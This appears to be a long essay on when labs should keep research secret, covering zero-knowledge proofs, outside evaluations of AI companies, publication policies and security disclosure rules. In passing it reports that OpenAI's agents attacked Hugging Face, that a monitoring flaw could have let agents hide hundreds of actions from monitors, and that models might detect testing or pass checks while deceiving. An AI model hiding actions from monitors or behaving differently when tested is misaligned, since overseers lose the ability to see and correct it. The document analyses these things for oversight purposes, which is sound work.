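Two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a better proof than Google's, although it did not have a better circuit. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes the errors the company's researcher found in Google's checking program. The program did not check that each operation in the circuit had a valid code number, so by supplying invalid numbers he could make it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, which allowed him to reset qubits in a way that no real quantum circuit can.

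Google's checking software accepted a forged proof that a quantum circuit used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer. Google then repaired the software. The forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims.

Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. The researcher found the errors only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for producing proofs. A lab that used a zero-knowledge proof but kept the checking program private would leave such errors in place and give readers little reason to believe the proof.

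### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June 2026, two months after the announcement, the French researcher Schrottenloher published open circuits of about the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use slightly more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. He released his code so that others could build and test the circuits.

Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that the main idea was already public. The most resource-intensive part of point addition is a multiplication, and a few months earlier the Google team had published a way to do such multiplications with less memory in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read the team's earlier papers could apply that method to point addition, and Gidney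 had not expected the secret to last the year.

Schrottenloher credits an earlier paper with the same idea. Older circuits divided numbers using the extended Euclidean algorithm, which updates two pairs of numbers side by side and needs memory for both. His circuit runs the algorithm on one pair, records each choice, and then replays the choices on the other pair. This takes less memory and performs the multiplication directly. He also took the overall structure of the attack from Google's announcement, which described it explicitly. He therefore started with a general approach and some of the techniques, as well as Google's figures to aim for.

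An open contest soon beat Google's result. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, competed to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. A program checked each entry, and the organisers published the entries for others to build on. By 26 July the contestants had cut the score by 86%, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, less than half of Google's 2.993 billion. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. The last row of the table gives a version of the winning circuit that the organisers adapted for the full attack.

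| Point-addition circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Circuit public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 | No |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted | 1,162 | 1.7 | Yes |

The figures are close enough to show that Google's secret no longer protected anything by the summer, although the teams counted some resources differently and accepted different error rates.

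### Whether the secrecy was worth it

Gidney now thinks Google should have published openly, and he raises three objections to announcing research through a zero-knowledge proof. First, the announcement attracts attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing it could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He says people were setting up a public point-addition challenge as a direct result of Google's paper. Second, knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. His example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, the proof reveals who has the secret, so a criminal or a government knows whom to threaten.

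All three apply to the invented lab, although competitors would be more likely to hire its staff than to threaten them.

In Google's defence, a cryptocurrency's developers can decide when to replace their cryptography without seeing an attacker's circuit. They need to know roughly how large a quantum computer would threaten them, and Google published that figure on 31 March, with evidence. If Google had stayed silent until it was willing to release the circuits, they might have waited much longer for it.

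This is a good argument for publishing the figures but a weaker one for withholding the circuits. Publishing the circuits on 31 March would have given defenders the same figures and let them check the details. Secrecy kept the circuits from attackers for two extra months, when nobody had a machine that could run them. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) argues that security teams had needed open circuits like Schrottenloher's in March so that they could test the numbers themselves. Its author sells advice on quantum risk, but the point about testing is sound. Trail of Bits similarly argues that a proof can warn people to repair something but cannot replace publishing the details later, because defenders also learn from them.

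Google could not have been sure in March that others would work out the method so quickly, although Gidney's account suggests that some of the team expected it. The method might have stayed secret longer if its main idea had not already been published. Gidney found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher matched it, and roughly ten months of that lead came before the announcement. The announcement may not have ended the lead, since Schrottenloher or someone else might have combined the papers anyway. A lab that plans to prove a claim while hiding the method should first reread everything it has published, as a competitor would.

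Google's team had a record of publishing similar results in full, so many readers would have believed its figures without a proof. The invented lab has no such record, so a proof could add more to its credibility, if the lab could state its claim in a form that a program can check.

### Why a safety claim is harder to prove

Google's claim was unusually well suited to a zero-knowledge proof because the circuit was a finite list of instructions, everyone agreed on what it should compute, and a program could test it quickly. Long and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions about open contests to goals that a machine can check efficiently. The claim that a training method makes models safer fails these conditions in several ways.

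Someone would first have to define "safer" precisely enough for a program to check. The invented lab's result depends on human reviewers' judgement. The lab could replace the reviewers with a public checking program, but a developer could then train a model that passes the check but still deceives people.

Random tests are also less informative about a model's safety than about Google's circuit. Google needed the circuit to be right on most inputs, which a random sample tests well. A model that behaves well on 99% of random questions could still do great harm on the other 1%, especially if users deliberately look for those questions or the model detects when it is being tested.

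The word "makes" in the claim implies a comparison between a model trained with the method and one trained without it. A dishonest lab could make its method look good by training the second model badly, and a proof that both models achieved their stated scores would not reveal this. The lab would have to prove how it trained each model, and readers would still have to judge whether the comparison was fair. To support the general claim, the result would also have to hold for larger models and for models that other companies build.

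The proof would also take an enormous amount of computation. Google's proof covered several billion steps of a computer processor, and proving a step takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations to write one token. A test with a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2,000 trillion operations, and training the model on a trillion tokens would take about 30 million times as many. Proof systems designed for neural networks may reduce the computation needed, but proving a whole training run would still take far more than proving a test.

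The lab could perhaps prove a narrower claim, that its finished model's answers passed a public checking program at least 94 times out of 100. It would first commit to the model's weights with a hash, then generate the test questions from that hash. Readers would learn that the lab has a model with that score and did not pick the questions, but not that the secret training step produced the score or that a high score means the model is honest.

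### Inspection in confidence

An outside evaluator can examine things that a proof cannot express. The lab shows the evaluator its method, data and staff under a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator publishes a judgement. Readers learn the named evaluator's conclusion but do not see all the evidence behind it. How useful the judgement is to them depends on who controls what the published report includes.

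Control over what outside evaluators can publish became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators who worked inside one company would take its secrets to another. One said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

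Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally removes confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major removals. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, but one person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

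Even a company acting in good faith would struggle to decide what to withhold, because the same facts can be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging a risk. With the invented step, for example, an evaluator explaining why the reasoning is faithful would have to mention the comparison with the model's internal activity, which is the research direction the lab wants to hide.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access, which may make them reluctant to offend them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. They said that OpenAI's comments had led them to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies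 from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

### What the evaluators could publish

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Having access did not stop METR from criticizing a company's work. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion.

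OpenAI set stricter terms when METR and Redwood carried out a pilot review of its system for monitoring AI agents in July and August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They still reported serious flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. But readers of the summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed something worse. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

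METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest result after the October dispute. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that the redactions were important, and list in general terms the evidence it could and could not discuss.

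METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Readers could not check either finding against the redacted data, and METR said the redactions limited how precisely it could report its estimates.

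Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and also give others "a roadmap" for going faster. As with the secrecy about GPT-4, outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

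Seventeen days later, Anthropic's critics could point to OpenAI's perplexity figures for comparison. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained similar scores for Anthropic's models, though he had no inside information. He argued that such scores could not be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. That may be true, but McCandlish was defending the redaction of causes, from which a competitor could learn much more than from scores. The newsletter also suggests a legal obstacle, since Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and rules limited what it could say until 14 December.

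A lab gives up very little by letting an evaluator disclose redactions. The disclosure reveals nothing technical, and it helps readers judge how far they can rely on a report. Without this right, a favourable report could mean that the evaluator found no problem or that the lab removed the problem from the text. An independent lab that needs public trust should grant the right before the evaluation begins, along with the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

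A small lab may also be unable to interest a well-known evaluator, and if it pays for the work, readers will wonder whether the money influenced the result. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to the Associated Press report, although it does accept free use of their models. The evaluator's staff would also pick up tacit knowledge. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators used devices that never left the building, which protects files but does not stop people from remembering what they learned.

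The evaluator could test the invented step with an experiment that a zero-knowledge proof cannot capture. It could train two small models that differ only in the secret step, plant its own deceptions, and have its own reviewers read the models' reasoning. It could then publish how many deceptions the reviewers caught in each model without revealing how the step works. If the lab had first published a hash of the training code it gave the evaluator, a later buyer could also confirm that the code they received was the same.

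## Publication rules AI labs have used, from silence to delay

A lab that has proved its claim still has to decide when, if ever, to publish the method. Several AI organisations have adopted rules or habits for this decision. These differ in who decides, what test a result has to pass, and how long it stays private.

### Silence by default at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has worked on AI alignment since about 2003. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Under the rule, set out in *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI kept results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI set no time limit, and Soares thought some delays might be very long. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI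 research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous AI research.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to align an AI system, and Soares could not tell whether the resulting ideas would also advance capabilities. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes an answer more trustworthy but doesn't help anyone calculate faster. MIRI would want to spread an idea like that as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Spreading an alignment idea like that might do harm, and nobody could reliably tell in advance which of the two examples an idea would resemble.

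Soares also had a psychological reason for the rule. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might have dangerous uses, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. The rule let them have an idea first and judge its dangers later. He thought outsiders would lose little, because half-formed ideas are hard to use. He compared outsiders to practical scientists who could skip Michael Faraday's journals and wait for Maxwell's equations.

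He admitted that the rule would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and raise money, would hear less outside criticism, would do less to speed up other researchers, and would have to put effort into keeping secrets. He still expected the rule to make MIRI's own research considerably faster.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the closed research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. MIRI gave up on the research partly because progress was slow. It is unclear whether secrecy slowed the work, since MIRI had no open version to compare it with and ambitious research often fails. But an outside critic might have found a flaw in the theory earlier,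 and other researchers cannot avoid MIRI's mistakes without knowing what they were.

Despite its secrecy, MIRI had raised about $6.4 million for the year by December 2020, more than two-thirds of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. During its 2025 fundraiser, a reader objected that withholding most of its work was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason for its sparse reporting, and that MIRI was looking for donors who would back speculative experiments without a full justification of each. He called a research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it produced "(essentially) nothing". MIRI had already made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023, and it planned to communicate its research results better.

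MIRI's reasons apply better to an early search for ideas than to a finished technique. The invented lab already knows that its training step works and saves a fifth of the compute, so it does not need to stay silent for years while it finds out whether the step has a capability spillover.

### Silence without a stated rule

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. Outsiders have to infer its publication rule from its conduct. In November 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how to train models to learn as efficiently as people do. Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He added that people's ability to learn this way proves it can be done and points to some principle of machine learning. On the six-level scale, his answer came close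 to disclosing that an idea exists, with a faint hint of its direction.

Sutskever gave arguments for and against working in seclusion. A secluded lab can concentrate on research, while a company that sells products has to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on it. The argument against seclusion is that people cannot grasp what powerful AI is like from an essay and need to see it working. He said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually. Even his general remarks caused confusion. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his later clarification that larger versions of current systems would keep improving, though something important would still be missing.

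Critics object that this kind of silence can hide the fact that a lab has nothing to reveal. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* criticizes Sutskever for declining to explain how computers will come to learn as people do, which it considers the essential point. A lab can refuse to explain itself whether it has a working method or only a vague hope, so the refusal is not evidence of either. A lab whose secret method doesn't work may still be honest. MIRI's researchers believed in their closed project, and outsiders learned that it had failed only when MIRI told them.

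In July 2026 SSI let one outsider, Nvidia, see its research. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced an investment in the company after getting "rare access." Nvidia has the expertise to judge such work, so its decision is some evidence that SSI has something valuable, but Nvidia also sells the processors that SSI will use. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that Sutskever described the research as concerned with overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, which is too broad to help a competitor much.

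A month later, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported that SSI had still published no research after two years. Investors were reportedly pressing for progress, and one said the first model was due within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* repeated speculation that the model could update its own weights as it read new material. If the rumour was right, SSI's research direction had begun to leak before the company announced anything. But Sutskever had talked to Patel about models that keep learning after release, so people may have been guessing from the interview.

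SSI had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia invested, largely on its founder's reputation. An unknown lab that refused to discuss its ideas could not expect investors to be so patient.

### The case for publishing almost nothing

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, wants individual researchers to be silent too. She argues that alignment has to succeed before anyone builds a superintelligence, so a publication is good only if it helps alignment more than capabilities. She thinks this is very rare, because far more people and money go into capabilities and an alignment method needs only small changes to become unsafe. She also thinks alignment researchers are more likely to already have the insights they need, so publication mostly informs capabilities researchers.

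She rejects the excuse that an idea is already public, because drawing attention to a known idea can still lead more people to use it. She would let trusted alignment researchers share ideas privately, but says no infrastructure for this exists and advises researchers to keep their ideas to themselves.

In effect, Leake claims that nearly every result fails the condition for a helpful copy, because the harm from the capability spillover, *c*, exceeds the expected safety benefit, *qs*. She offers no measurements, and the claim looks wrong for research with little spillover, such as ways to verify how much compute a training run used.

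Isolated researchers also repeat one another's work and miss errors. Soares acknowledged the risk of duplicated effort when he defended MIRI's rule, and Trail of Bits found the flaws in Google's quantum proof only because Google had published its checking program. Leake accepts that secrecy makes alignment harder but thinks the current openness is worse. By her own standard, though, secrecy is justified only if it slows capability research more than alignment research. That is doubtful if alignment researchers are few and scattered while a large company can share ideas internally among thousands of employees.

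In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use the technology. Later, he thought, openness about science and code could narrow the gap between the leading developers, and a leader with a small advantage cannot pause for safety work without risking its lead. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, which lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety and supervise its plans.

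The invented step would count as both a safety technique and a scientific advance, so neither Bostrom's categories nor Anthropic's could settle whether to publish it.

### Conjecture's three classes

Conjecture assigns each project one of three levels of secrecy. Only people named on a written list may know about a *secret* project. Staff may discuss a *private* project with particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or another safety organisation, and a *public* project with anybody. Conjecture classifies whole projects because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred, although this also hides some harmless information.

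At Conjecture, an "infohazard coordinator", initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every secret. Anyone can ask him to start a project in secret, and he has to justify a refusal. Every member and the coordinator must consent before a secret project becomes private. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before a private project becomes public. Conjecture was considering Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, as the outsiders. Project leaders review the access lists every quarter, but no project becomes public just because time has passed.

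Secrets are easier to keep when fewer people know them. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, as assumed earlier, a project that five people know about has a 77% chance of staying secret.

Requiring everyone's consent also blocks releases that would do good. Suppose publishing a result would do good, but each of the eight people who know it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that all eight agree is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the result will probably stay private.

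The rules are also hard on staff. Most of Conjecture's employees socialized mainly with colleagues, and people on secret projects could not talk to most of those colleagues about their work. The company warned that stressed or isolated people are more likely to break secrecy, and considered not assigning anyone to secret projects alone. If someone asked directly, staff were supposed to admit that a secrecy policy prevented them from answering. But they were also advised to usually avoid implying that there was a secret at all, and an employee at a conference might find it difficult to do both.

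Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account. But outsiders cannot judge how well the rules worked, because they cannot see what stayed secret.

### Case-by-case review at Anthropic

Anthropic weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. It does not sort projects into fixed classes, and an employee explained in an online discussion that it regards no research area as automatically safe to publish. Anthropic has said much less about how its review works than Conjecture did about its own.

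Two Anthropic researchers gave similar accounts in private conversations, one in late 2023 and the other in 2025. The first said Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt the company commercially, though it did not publish everything. The second said researchers were generally very free to publish, and teams often weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Some safety research therefore goes unpublished because nobody has found the time to write it up, not because it is secret.

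The most recent example of the practice is Anthropic's redaction of METR's assessment in November 2026. Anthropic was worried about helping other developers go faster, which fits the test the employee had described. It was also worried about commercial harm, which the employee did not mention, so either the test has widened or it always allowed for commercial interests.

A case-by-case review can separate parts of a result that a general rule would treat alike. A reviewer could approve the hypothetical lab's deception figures and hold back its training settings. But outsiders can't predict or check the decisions, and the reviewers work for the company that profits from secrecy. In a lab of eight people, they would probably also be the technique's inventors.

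### Delay at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, during which finished results stayed unpublished. Researchers also had to persuade several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might benefit competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

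Avoiding embarrassment and protecting a technique from competitors are different reasons for holding back a paper. A paper that shows a weakness in Gemini may embarrass Google without teaching a competitor how to build a better model, and users would want to know about the weakness immediately. DeepMind still published safety work despite the embargo, including a report of more than 100 pages on its approach to AGI safety that same month, but outsiders cannot count the papers that researchers decided not to submit.

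OpenAI had tried another form of delay in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It feared that people would use the largest version to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It therefore chose a *staged release*, publishing versions with increasing numbers of parameters and doing a check between releases.

| Date in 2019 | Who released a model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | 124 million |
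| May | OpenAI | 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI | 774 million |
| 22 August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen | 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI decided on each release after looking at evidence of misuse, research by outside partners, and what other groups were doing. It did not fix the dates in advance.

Other people rebuilt the largest model before OpenAI released it. OpenAI had described the design in a paper in February, so anyone copying it mainly lacked the data, the training code and the weights. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, announced a copy in June but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. Gokaslan and Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, trained their copy using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that people trying to detect machine-written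 text needed such models.

OpenAI held back its largest model for nearly eleven weeks after theirs appeared. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In tests at Cornell University, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the largest model added little danger from more believable text. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text. The nine-month delay gave OpenAI time to gather useful evidence and build a partial defence. Nobody can say whether it prevented misuse, because there might have been none anyway.

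### Fixed dates and triggers

DeepMind's reported embargo ends after a set period, while OpenAI waited for evidence. A fixed date is easy to plan around, and anyone who knows it can check whether the lab kept to it. But the date can fall at the wrong time. Under the invented rates used earlier for lead time, a silent lab has a 39% chance of losing its lead within six months. If that happens, the rest of the embargo keeps the technique from everyone else without protecting the lab.

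A trigger ties publication to an event, such as a rival publishing the same method or a defence becoming ready. This avoids pointless waiting, but a rival that uses the method without publishing it never sets off the trigger. A lab that profits from delay can also keep deciding that the defence needs more work. The lab could limit both problems by letting an outsider judge whether the event has happened and by agreeing to publish after nine months at the latest. Computer security has long used similar deadlines.

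Waiting until a defence was ready made sense for GPT-2 because the model was the threat, but a safety technique is itself a defence, so other developers' systems go without it for as long as the lab waits. A delay would still be worthwhile if the lab used it to finish something that made other developers more likely to adopt the safety part of the technique, such as a monitoring tool that works with their models.

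Delaying publication cannot stop others from rediscovering a result independently, and it does not improve safety if nobody uses the time. Soares pointed out that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort finding it themselves.

### When several groups hold the same secret

Leahy and the Brown graduates held roughly the same secret. Leahy chose not to release it, but this kept the model private for only about ten weeks, because Gokaslan and Cohen were more optimistic about release and went ahead. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg had described this pattern in 2016 as the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several groups can act alone, the group that most overestimates the benefits of acting decides for all of them.

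Suppose that releasing something would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise. Nobody releases it only if every group judges correctly, so

chance that at least one group releases it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, the chance is 10% for one group, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Ordinary mistakes are enough for this to happen, even if no group is reckless. If the groups share evidence, their mistakes will tend to coincide and the chance will be lower.

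Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which each group gives weight to what the others think. The groups could discuss the decision, vote on it, or follow a rule they agreed on beforehand. If the five groups released only when a majority voted to, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to about 1%. But labs that keep their techniques secret don't know who else has them, so they cannot hold such a vote.

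*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* addresses a closely related problem among alignment researchers who disagree about what is dangerous. (An "exfohazard" is information that does harm if it becomes widely known.) If everyone passes on whatever looks harmless to them, the truly dangerous ideas will get out too, and people who expect this will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them. It proposes that researchers keep each other's secrets even if the supposed danger seems absurd to them, unless they also learned the information independently.

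One commenter suggested a time limit for this duty, so that someone who would have found the idea a week later has to stay silent for only a week. That is fair in principle but hard to apply, because a competitor's engineer who has heard about the invented step may honestly believe they would have thought of it soon, and nobody can check whether they are right.

### Private sharing and its critics

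Criticism of AI labs for not publishing safety research grew in 2025. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher there said approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. Critics argued that safety teams at different companies were probably repeating one another's work, and that some developers were building stronger models without protections that others already had. They acknowledged that lack of time probably explained most of the unpublished work. The 2026 dispute over what outside evaluators could publish involved a similar complaint about the evidence behind safety claims.

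Self-driving car companies have had a similar commercial motive for secrecy. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Customers can see the benefit of a car that crashes less often.

The incentive may be weaker for catastrophic risks from AI. Customers gain very little by choosing the supplier least likely to cause a disaster, since a disaster would harm everyone whichever supplier they chose. If so, companies have a commercial reason to hoard only the techniques that also prevent everyday failures. But many techniques for reducing catastrophic risk do this too. A model that secretly uses its owner's processors for its own purposes is a warning sign for safety researchers and an expense for the customer. Faithful reasoning is also valuable in both ways, so the invented lab has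 the full commercial incentive.

Private sharing is meant to spread safety knowledge among companies without making it public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company's lawyers might approve exchanges through such a channel that they would never allow in a public paper. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how the forum enforces it or how much the members share. A company also gives up less of its advantage by telling a rival about a newly discovered threat than by sharing a training method that saves money.

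Smaller organisations can make their own arrangements for sharing secrets. When Conjecture works with another organisation on a secret project, each side's coordinator gets access, and the two sides name someone they both trust to settle disputes about disclosure. This relies mostly on reputation, because the alignment community is small and people would remember who leaked. Reputation would restrain a large company much less if the secret were worth $200 million per training run. An independent lab would also need a contract, and might struggle to prove a breach, since the company could say its own researchers had discovered the technique themselves.

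## Disclosure rules in computer security

Security researchers face a similar decision whenever they find a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should prevent. They can keep the flaw to themselves, tell the company that makes the software, or tell everyone. Security researchers have tried all three and kept better records of the results than AI labs have.

### From secrecy to deadlines

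Locksmiths tend to keep knowledge of flaws in locks within the trade. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that locksmiths called him irresponsible, while his own field was used to publishing flaws. The locksmiths' objection was reasonable, because he admitted that owners had no simple and completely effective defence short of giving up master keys.

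Software companies have similarly argued that publishing a flaw before it is fixed exposes users to attack. Supporters of *full disclosure*, who posted complete descriptions of flaws to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq in the 1990s, replied that attackers might already know about a flaw. They also argued that users could not protect themselves against flaws they did not know about, and that companies had little reason to hurry while a flaw stayed secret.

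*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the researcher then publishes the details. Originally, the company decided how long the repair would take. Project Zero (2019) reports that Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade and found that many repairs took more than six months and that companies never repaired some flaws.

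Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. It gives each company 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes the flaw whether or not it has been repaired. By July 2025 it had applied this deadline to 2,131 flaws, and companies had repaired all but 95 in time, counting a 14-day extension for repairs that were nearly ready. Over seven years, one company became 40% faster to respond. These are the team's own figures, and it had no comparison group, but the delays were far shorter than those Google's researchers had seen when companies set the timing.

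The deadline works as a threat only if Project Zero sometimes publishes flaws that nobody has repaired. The team argues that this hardly helps attackers, because a typical report describes one part of an attack that needs several, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another flaw. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Project Zero is claiming that almost nobody is in the "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a discovery but could not have made it. For an independent lab's technique, that zone includes the competitor the lab is worried about.

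### One flaw from report to publication

On 23 July 2026 Project Zero reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft, starting a 90-day period ending on 21 October. Microsoft released a fix on 11 August, 19 days after the report. Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, gives the same date for the first user's device known to be protected.

Project Zero then waited another 30 days so that users could install the update, as its "90+30" rule has required since 2021. The technical details were therefore due to be published on 10 September. If Microsoft had done nothing, they would have become public on 21 October.

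In November 2026 Project Zero changed the rule. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that Project Zero would publish details a fixed number of days after the report, regardless of when the flaw was repaired. The period is 90 days at first, then falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The table applies each version of the rule to the Windows flaw.

| Rule | When details become public | Date for the Windows flaw |
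|---|---|---|
| 90+30 | 30 days after a timely repair, otherwise day 90 | 10 September 2026 |
| Full 90 | Day 90 | 21 October 2026 |
| Full 60 | Day 60 | 21 September 2026 |
| Full 30 | Day 30 | 22 August 2026 |

The first version of the new rule keeps details private for longer than the old one did when a company repairs flaws as quickly as Microsoft did here. It is stricter only with companies that take more than 60 days. Project Zero accepted this partly because it wanted a rule that software could apply automatically. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with companies about whether each one counts as repaired.

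### Announcing only that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that comes close to the first disclosure level. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero publishes the names of the company and the product, the date of the report and the deadline. The notice gives no technical details, and Willis (2025) describes it as an alert that does not show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

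The notices were meant for companies that build products from other companies' software. A chip maker may fix its driver (the program that operates the chip) months before a phone maker sends the fix to phones. Willis hoped that early notice would lead the phone maker to ask for the fix sooner, and that a public record would show how long each fix took to reach users.

The results are hard to interpret. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists fix times for 37 separate flaws reported between June and December 2025. Companies fixed 24 of them (65%) within 90 days, compared with about 85% of the flaws Project Zero had reported since February 2015. Three flaws in Google's own BigWave component took about 200 days each to fix. Companies did better in 2026. Of the 46 flaws whose deadlines had passed by 3 November, they fixed 37 (80%) within 90 days.

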